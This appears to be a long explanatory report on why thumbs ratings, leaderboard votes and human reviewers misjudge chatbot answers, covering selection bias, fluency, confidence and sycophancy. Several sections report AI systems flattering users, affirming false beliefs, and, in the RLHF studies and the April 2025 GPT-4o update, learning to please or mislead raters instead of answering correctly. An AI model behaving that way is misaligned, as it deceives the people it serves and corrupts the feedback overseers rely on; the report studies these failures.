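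Several of those interviewed gave up after a certain point. One stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task that wasn't working after 15 to 20 minutes. The worst conversations may therefore end with less feedback than the mildly disappointing ones. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 2,000 complaints typed to the Chinese assistant, where more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint. Another of Sharma and colleagues' participants held back from correcting the chatbot while learning from its answers. People who are still learning a subject also have difficulty spotting plausible errors.

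Better tools can draw out more detailed feedback. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which lets users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, and get help putting a vague objection into words. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and one with ChatGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. However, they had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. The experiment therefore shows that better tools can help people who are already working with a chatbot explain themselves, but not whether people who now give no feedback would start giving it.

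### Songs people chose to rate

Researchers who study recommendation systems met the same difficulty before chatbots were common. A music service uses listeners' ratings to predict which songs a listener will like, but each listener has rated only a few songs. Marlin and Zemel (2009) observed in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that nearly all work in the field assumed that the missing ratings were missing at random, meaning that a listener's opinion of a song had no effect on whether he rated it.

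In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin and colleagues (2007) tested the assumption that users' opinions of a song don't affect whether they rate it. They asked users of Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, to each rate ten songs picked at random from a random set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with the ones users had given to songs of their own choosing. The two sets of ratings differed markedly. Many users also said that their opinion of a song did affect whether they rated it.

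The random ratings were also useful for testing. A method that learns from self-selected ratings can do well when tested on more of them because, as Marlin explained in a 2009 talk, the biases in the two sets cancel out. Its fault appears only when researchers test it on songs that users did not choose. On the random ratings, methods that modelled why ratings were missing predicted significantly better than methods that did not. A chatbot developer who checks a new model against more thumbs data can miss the same kind of fault.

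In a related study of eBay, Dellarocas and Wood estimated how satisfied the traders who left no rating had been. This is hard because a silent trader may be content, indifferent or annoyed, and the site records all three in the same way.

### The raw score in the worked example

In the worked example, users give a thumbs-up to 800 good answers and 100 plausible errors, and a thumbs-down to 400 visible errors. The developer therefore sees 900 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so 69% of the ratings are positive, even though 90% of all the answers satisfied the people who received them.

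The size of the gap depends on how readily each group clicks. Let *s* be the share of answers that satisfied the user, *a* the response rate for those answers, and *b* the response rate for the rest. Then

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (*a* / *b*)

Here nine answers satisfy the user for every one that doesn't, but satisfied users are only a quarter as likely to click. Nine times a quarter is 2.25, which is the ratio of 900 to 400. The developer sees only this ratio, which would be the same if 69% of answers satisfied their users and everybody clicked equally often, or if half of them did and satisfied users were 2.25 times as likely to click. Statistical corrections try to estimate *a* / *b* from other information, because it can't be calculated from the thumbs alone.

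The score is also an inaccurate measure of correctness, though the gap is smaller. Only 80% of the answers were good. Plausible errors raise satisfaction to 90%, but differences in who clicks lower the score by 21 points, to 69%. The two effects partly cancel, leaving the score 11 points below the share of good answers. With more plausible errors or less irritable users, the score could instead be too high.

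### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far a self-selected average is from the truth. Applied to ratings, it is

average of the ratings − average over all answers = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across all answers between whether the user rated the answer and whether it satisfied them. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate an answer, and negative if dissatisfied users are more likely to. In the example it is about −0.079, which most people would call negligible.

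The second term depends on *f*, the share of answers that users rate. If they rated every answer, *f* would be 1, and the term and the error would both be zero. The term equals 1 when *f* is one half and grows as *f* shrinks. In the example, users rated 1,300 of 100,000 answers, so *f* is 1.3% and the term multiplies the effect of the small correlation by 8.7.

The third term, σ, is the standard deviation of satisfaction, or how much it varies from answer to answer. If every answer satisfied its user, σ would be zero and a single rating would be enough. If 90% of answers satisfy their users, σ is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.21, the 21 points by which the score falls short.

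Meng also converts such an error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give an equally accurate estimate on average. For a large population this is approximately

*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / ρ²

In the example, the developer could get an estimate as accurate as the one from 1,300 clicks by picking about two answers at random and finding out whether each had satisfied its user. Her estimate from two answers would typically be off by 0.3 / √2, or 21 percentage points.

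Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He used a large survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even a correlation that small would make an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

Collecting more clicks doesn't help if *f* stays the same. Suppose the chatbot becomes a hundred times more popular and gives 10 million answers. The developer now has 130,000 ratings, but the score is still 69% because none of the three terms has changed. The usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, shrinks from 2.5 points to a quarter of a point, so she becomes more confident in the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

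Raising *f* may not help either. If a more prominent button doubled every response rate, the developer would get 1,800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down, so 69% of ratings would again be positive. The second term would fall from 8.7 to 6.1, but the correlation would strengthen from −0.079 to −0.113 and cancel the gain. The score improves only if satisfied and dissatisfied users click at more similar rates. If both clicked on 1% of answers, the developer would have only 1,000 ratings, and 90% of them would be positive.

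Meng's identity assumes that people report truthfully and correctly, so it covers the gap between the ratings and users' satisfaction but not the gap between satisfaction and correctness. Also, nobody can calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because every answer in that sample has a rating. Meng could estimate ρ for the election because officials counted the votes, but a developer would need to find out how satisfied users were when they left no rating.

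### When the score changes

Developers often watch the trend in ratings more closely than the level, on the reasoning that a constant bias drops out of the comparison. This works only if the bias really is constant, and three quite different events would raise the score in the example by about the same amount:

| What changes | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 400 | 69% |
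| The developer fixes half the visible errors | 950 | 200 | 83% |
| Annoyed users click half as often | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| Satisfied users click twice as often | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Only the first of these events improves the chatbot. The second could happen if users came to believe that nobody reads the ratings, and the third if the developer began asking "Was this helpful?" after a successful task. The number of clicks rises by about 70% in the third case, which helps identify it, but barely differs between the first two.

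Dissatisfied users may also leave. *Reading Between the Lines* compared developers' tone over four weeks with whether they used Cider Chat at all in the following four. Those who sounded more negative were somewhat less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, and there could be many other reasons for leaving. Dissatisfied users are likely to give thumbs-down, so a chatbot's score can rise when they leave.

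Small changes in the share of positive ratings are particularly hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings in Anthropic's data were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The paper treats trends in this data as informative but warns that the raters are self-selected. Even with no change in satisfaction, the share would have fallen by this much if dissatisfied users' likelihood of clicking had risen 13% relative to that of satisfied users.

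### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a score θᵢ so that its chance of beating model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win, and the lower-scored model becomes less likely to win as the gap widens. A win by the lower-scored model therefore changes the scores more than a win by the higher-scored model does.

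In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the top of a model ranking depends on a few votes. They estimated how far each vote moved the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

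This is a worst case, found by searching for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would rarely change anything. The models are also old, and the top two had nearly equal scores. This doesn't mean the wrong model came first, but anyone who chose between them by rank was relying on a difference that two votes could have reversed. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, said some of the influential votes looked like mistakes, perhaps caused by a misclick or inattention (*Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, MIT News, 2026).

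A ranking based on expert votes was harder to change. MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 expert votes (2.7%) before a different model ranked first. They think the experts and the questions probably explain the difference.

More votes would make a public ranking less sensitive to any two of them, but the voters would still be people who chose to visit the site and asked their own questions. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for harmful answers in the LMSYS conversations, which came from Chatbot Arena.

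## Why fluent and agreeable answers are rated too highly

If every user rated every answer, there would be no selection bias, but the ratings would still be wrong about some answers because a rating records what the user believes when he clicks. A landlord who asks about his tenant's deposit can see whether the answer is clear, thorough and confident, and whether it suits him, but not whether it states the law correctly. He may find out months later at a tribunal, but his thumbs-up stays in the data unless the developer asks him again.

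### How well readers can judge an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults a series of questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. They asked participants to judge, as they read each answer, how likely it was to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

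Participants trusted a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users never see, were higher for the correct answer in 75% to 78% of such pairs. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

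Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were correct. This is weaker evidence, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. People used to better answers might have guessed too high for that reason alone.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Their doubts were therefore a poor guide to its errors. Users who don't know a subject may similarly give a thumbs-down to a correct answer.

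These models are several generations old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. The experiment can't show whether readers would find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot.

### Fluency

Nearly all AI answers read well, so the quality of the writing gives readers little help in judging accuracy. When a person writes badly, by contrast, readers may suspect that he has been careless with the facts too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by language models. Fewer than 1% contained mistakes of grammar or spelling.

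A different group of crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request lowered it much less. A model would therefore score higher by guessing than by declining to answer.

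As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong request. They asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy regardless of the request, so an accurate guide to mending a bicycle should still have been rated accurate if somebody had asked about baking bread. The crowdworkers nevertheless reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge the details. If so, a fluent answer could get undeserved credit for accuracy, although this test only showed a bad impression lowering accuracy ratings.

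Answers that seemed to use more complex language got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in these answers, so the higher scores may have been partly deserved.

### Length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was.

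Longer explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. People picked the correct answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with nine-word explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

A longer explanation gives readers more reasons to believe an answer, but readers who lack the expertise to check the answer can't check those reasons either. A landlord asking about a deposit deadline would probably be more impressed by four paragraphs on deposit law than by one sentence, even if both gave the same wrong deadline. This effect has a limit outside experiments, because users aren't paid to read and may find four paragraphs annoying if they wanted a quick answer.

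### Confidence

The same experiment varied how confident the explanations sounded. Different explanations began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure, or not sure of the answer. Participants adjusted their own confidence to match, and the effect was strong for all three models.

A confident tone seems to be a poor reason to trust an answer, because it tells readers very little about how certain the model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive models' explanations sounded with the models' internal certainty and found almost no correlation (0.064). The study scored assertiveness automatically, and the scores matched human readers' impressions only moderately well (a correlation of 0.55).

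Hosking and colleagues tested how an assertive tone affects people's judgement of facts. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own more careful counts. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, when they actually contained fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

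The overall correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges.

Suppose one chatbot tells a landlord that he has 60 days to return a tenant's deposit, and another says that the limit depends on where the flat is and that he should check the local rules. If 60 days is wrong, the second answer is much better. But it sounds less knowledgeable and leaves him with work to do, so he may well rate it lower.

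Better wording can help readers judge how far to trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a system that sounds sure only when that probability is high. Participants' confidence then tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because recognising that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to work out the right one.

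### Agreement

People also give high ratings to answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in which a chatbot approves of the user's actions or character. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with what the user says. For example, if a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that he did what was right for him, it flatters him by contradicting him.

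Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

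Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot set to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how people who got sycophantic replies differed from those who got disapproving ones.

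| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 15% higher | 9% higher |

People gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies, which left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. The people they had quarrelled with could not rate the chatbot.

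Agreement had this effect whether or not the reply was friendly. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, mechanical one. The style made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to people's willingness to make amends. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but sycophancy influenced them just as much as it influenced people who thought an AI had written the reply.

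Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two kinds of reply and asked all of them for a rating. The difference in ratings must therefore come from how people judged the replies, not from selection bias in who chose to give feedback.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether people reward approval or punish disapproval. A model in training would learn much the same thing from either. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, as Cheng and colleagues had asked for ambiguous quarrels. The disapproving chatbot may have been unfair to some participants, who then had good reason to rate it lower. All three experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and only Americans took part.

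### Thumbs ratings of harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Anthropic's thumbs data, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. It examined "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with moral judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. In one type of conversation, Claude assured users that mundane events proved a conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote messages to users' romantic partners, which the users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

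*Who's in Charge?* used more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model flagged those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the rated conversations as a whole, whether the potential disempowerment involved false beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

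The study also identified conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. This is what one would expect if ratings reflect what users believe when they give them. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped them see it, while someone who sent a message Claude drafted and then watched the relationship suffer knows that something went wrong.

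The low ratings are less informative than they look. The classifier identified harmful actions and judgements partly by the regret users expressed, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. It would have missed users who acted on bad advice and never returned to the conversation. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because the classifier did not rely on users being pleased to identify those cases.

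Users might have rated these conversations highly without preferring them to better ones. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the practical help and overlooked the flattery. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. Users also chose whether to leave a rating. If contented users click more readily after an intimate conversation than after a technical one, intimate conversations will have a higher share of thumbs-up even when people like both equally. Cheng and colleagues' experiments avoid these problems but are artificial, while the thumbs data come from real use. Both point in the same direction, which makes the result more credible.

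The share of rated conversations that the study flagged also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The topics changed over that period, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The rise may still reflect a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations deserve a flag and that 400 are complaints about code that doesn't work. If a better model halves the complaints about code, 800 conversations remain and the same 50 deserve a flag. The share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though Claude is behaving no worse. *Who's in Charge?* mentions this possibility among others, including that users have become more willing to confide in Claude, but doesn't identify a cause.

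### Correcting the worked example for who clicks

In the worked example, 80% of the answers are good, but the score is 69%. Plausible errors raise the score by 10 points, and differences in who clicks lower it by 21. Correcting for who clicks would still leave the score 10 points too high.

Suppose the developer learns the exact response rates. Satisfied users click 1% of the time, so each thumbs-up stands for 100 answers. Dissatisfied users click 4% of the time, so each thumbs-down stands for 25. The 900 thumbs-up then represent 90,000 answers and the 400 thumbs-down represent 10,000, which gives a corrected score of 90%.

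This correction completely removes the effect of who clicks, but the estimate goes from 11 points too low to 10 points too high. The error is only one point smaller, and the developer now thinks the chatbot is better than it is.

Correcting for who clicks can even make the estimate less accurate. If dissatisfied users were 2.25 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, instead of four times, the developer would see 900 thumbs-up and 225 thumbs-down. The raw score would be 80%, which is correct by luck. Adjusting perfectly for who clicks would again give 90%, which is 10 points too high.

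In practice, some good answers annoy people, as when a chatbot tells the landlord that he has to return the money next week. If 3,000 of the 80,000 good answers displeased users, satisfaction would be 87%, and the corrected score would be 7 points too high instead of 10. Nobody can calculate this error from ratings alone, even complete ones, because it depends on how many of the answers people liked were wrong.

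### What happens when a model trains on ratings

So far the model has stayed the same while the developer tried to measure it. When ratings become part of the reward signal, the model changes in whatever way raises them. It can get fewer thumbs-down by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that users don't notice. Suppose that training changes half of the visible errors in the example:

| | Good | Visible errors | Plausible errors | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score |
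|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 400 | 69% |
| Half the visible errors become good answers | 85,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 950 | 200 | 83% |
| Half the visible errors become plausible errors | 80,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 950 | 200 | 83% |

The two kinds of training lead to identical ratings, but only one increases the number of good answers, by 5,000. With the other, if one plausible error in ten still harms an outsider, the number of people harmed rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Correcting for which users click doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since 95% of users are satisfied in both. Which one happens depends on what the model can learn more easily, and it may be easier to learn to make mistakes less noticeable than to answer correctly.

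Some evidence suggests that real training has changed how answers sound. Hosking and colleagues compared several models and found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a model that learned from upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange began to write long answers of lower quality.

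### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The best-documented case of ratings affecting a widely used chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and soon withdrew. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and was also more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. The company had reason to want the new signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

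A new signal can do this even if nobody alters the old one, because training follows the combined score. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, and the model can either point out her share of the blame or tell her that she was right. The scores and weights here are invented:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Combined, weighted 80:20 | Combined, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
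| Frank answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The main signal always scores the frank answer higher. But once the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and training makes it more common. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model, which run on fixed sets of questions, generally had good results. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to it and said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about changes in tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

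OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the unease of a few experts and released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded, partly from user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

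The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had also trained on. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test. Tests of music recommendations that used self-selected ratings had the same weakness. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic replies even when every participant gave a rating.

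OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It says each change may have played a part and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. The case shows that good ratings can accompany a bad update. Because OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, it is unclear how much training on user ratings contributed to the problem.

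OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, and that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. Volunteers may explain their opinions better than people who only click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they are also self-selected and may like flattery just as much.

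### Can training on approval teach a model to mislead?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure directly whether training makes errors harder to spot. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict people's judgements and provides the reward signal.

Wen and colleagues used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They asked people to judge each model's work from before and after its training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and paid them more if they were right.

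After the models were trained, people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly any more accurate. People also approved a larger share of the wrong answers, up from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some passed the simple checks that judges tended to run but failed more demanding ones.

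These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their experimental evidence as partial, but think the bugs alone are serious enough to undermine the original conclusions.

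The increase from 41% to 65% is not safe to rely on, but the 41% starting figure depends much less on the disputed training and is already high. People who had the passage in front of them and a bonus for being right still approved about two in five of the wrong answers in this comparison. A user at home gets no bonus and often has no passage to check.

Chandna and colleagues also point out that most RLHF relies on paid annotators, whose feedback differs from that of users. Annotators may have instructions and time to check facts. Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own behaviour, so they have more reason to favour answers that flatter them. Even if ordinary RLHF doesn't teach models to mislead annotators, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might teach them to please users.

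*Who's in Charge?* offers some counter-evidence. It tested whether an Anthropic preference model of the kind used to train Claude would favour disempowering answers, as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed to. The researchers took 360 invented conversations designed to provoke such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model choose the best of a few randomly selected replies, and gradually increased the number it could choose from. Its preferences affect the result more strongly when it has more replies to choose from, so if it favoured disempowering replies, it would choose them more often as the number grew.

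Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common when the preference model chose among finished replies. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't share the apparent bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it didn't correct that bias either, and it sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available. The conversations were artificial, and the Claude model that classified the replies sometimes treated two nearly identical ones differently. Choosing among finished replies also only approximates training, which can produce replies that the original model would never have written.

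## How reviewers take on the model's errors

Paid reviewers have more time than users and no stake in a stranger's dispute with his tenant. But a reviewer usually has to read the chatbot's answer to judge it, and a confident statement that the landlord has 60 days to return the deposit may persuade her too.

Reviewer inheritance occurs when reviewers take on the systematic errors of the model they are reviewing. Reviewers' own mistakes tend to make the model look better in some cases and worse in others, but inherited mistakes make it look better. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but careful reviewers can inherit errors too.

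Reviewers can take on a model's errors in three ways. The model's answer can sway a reviewer's judgement of the case she is reviewing. She can also learn a wrong rule from repeated exposure to the model's answers and keep using it when she works without the model. And if a model summarises or selects what she reads, she can judge all of it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Checking a model's suggestions

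In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement giving the AI's supposed figure for one type of emissions in one year, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these statements themselves instead of using a real AI, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right figures.

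Workers caught 82% of the errors in which the suggestion garbled a number, for instance by swapping two digits, and about 77% of those in which it gave a real figure from the wrong year or category. The bottom of every screen listed rules about which figures count, such as the rule that a figure has to cover the whole company. Workers caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of these rules.

A garbled number is easier to spot than a figure that breaks a rule, which can look plausible to someone who doesn't understand the rule. The exact percentages rest on very few tables, since at most seven of the ten suggestions were wrong, and one hard table could account for much of the gap. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a suggestion whether it was correct or wrong, so the errors didn't slow them down.

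Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying hard without knowing enough to do better.

The researchers also required half of the workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors.

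Such a requirement raises the model's score by reducing rejections, even if the reviewers are right equally often. A developer who checked only the reviewers' accuracy would not see the harm. A review form that asks for an explanation only when the reviewer rejects an answer could raise the score in the same way.

Attitudes to AI made more difference than the bonus did. A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with unfavourable views missed fewer errors than those with favourable views and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably think better of AI than most people do, and so may miss errors when they review AI systems.

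The experiment favoured sceptics, however. Beck and colleagues scored workers on their last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. A reviewer who distrusts everything does fairly well on that mix. If 90% of the suggestions had been right, the sceptics' habit of rejecting good ones would have lowered their scores much more.

Everyone in this experiment worked with suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors workers accepted because of the model. A worker who misunderstood the rules might have picked the same wrong figure unaided. To measure the model's influence, researchers have to know what people would have concluded without it.

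### Questioning the model and looking things up

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then questioned a model as they liked and revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each person, it was right on three questions and wrong on one.

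People were right 55% of the time on their own, slightly better than guessing, and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept all of them.

Talking with the model made people more confident in its answer, whether or not it was right. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. The chance of a £6 bonus had no significant effect.

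In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. A reviewer who reads a finished conversation can't ask follow-up questions, so she is less likely to find such contradictions.

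Online research didn't solve the problem either. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers' final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether the model also suggested what to look up. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

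Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would explain this. A reviewer who has just read that the limit is 60 days may search for "60-day deposit limit", find a place where that is the law, and stop looking. But the freelancers weren't experts, and they might have misread the sources on some questions even without seeing the model's answer.

Earlier research was more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well partly by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else, a strategy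 that works only while reviewers know things the model doesn't.

Both of Recchia and colleagues' studies used models from 2023, and better models may be more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate.

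Professionals are susceptible too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes an experiment in which clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written scenarios. Wrong recommendations from an AI made their choices less accurate than at baseline. In an experiment by Adam and colleagues (2022) on responses to mental health emergencies, biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while people who received no recommendations made unbiased decisions. Vicente and Matute also cite work on mammography by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as evidence that wrong recommendations can impair clinicians' decisions.

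### Errors that persist without the model

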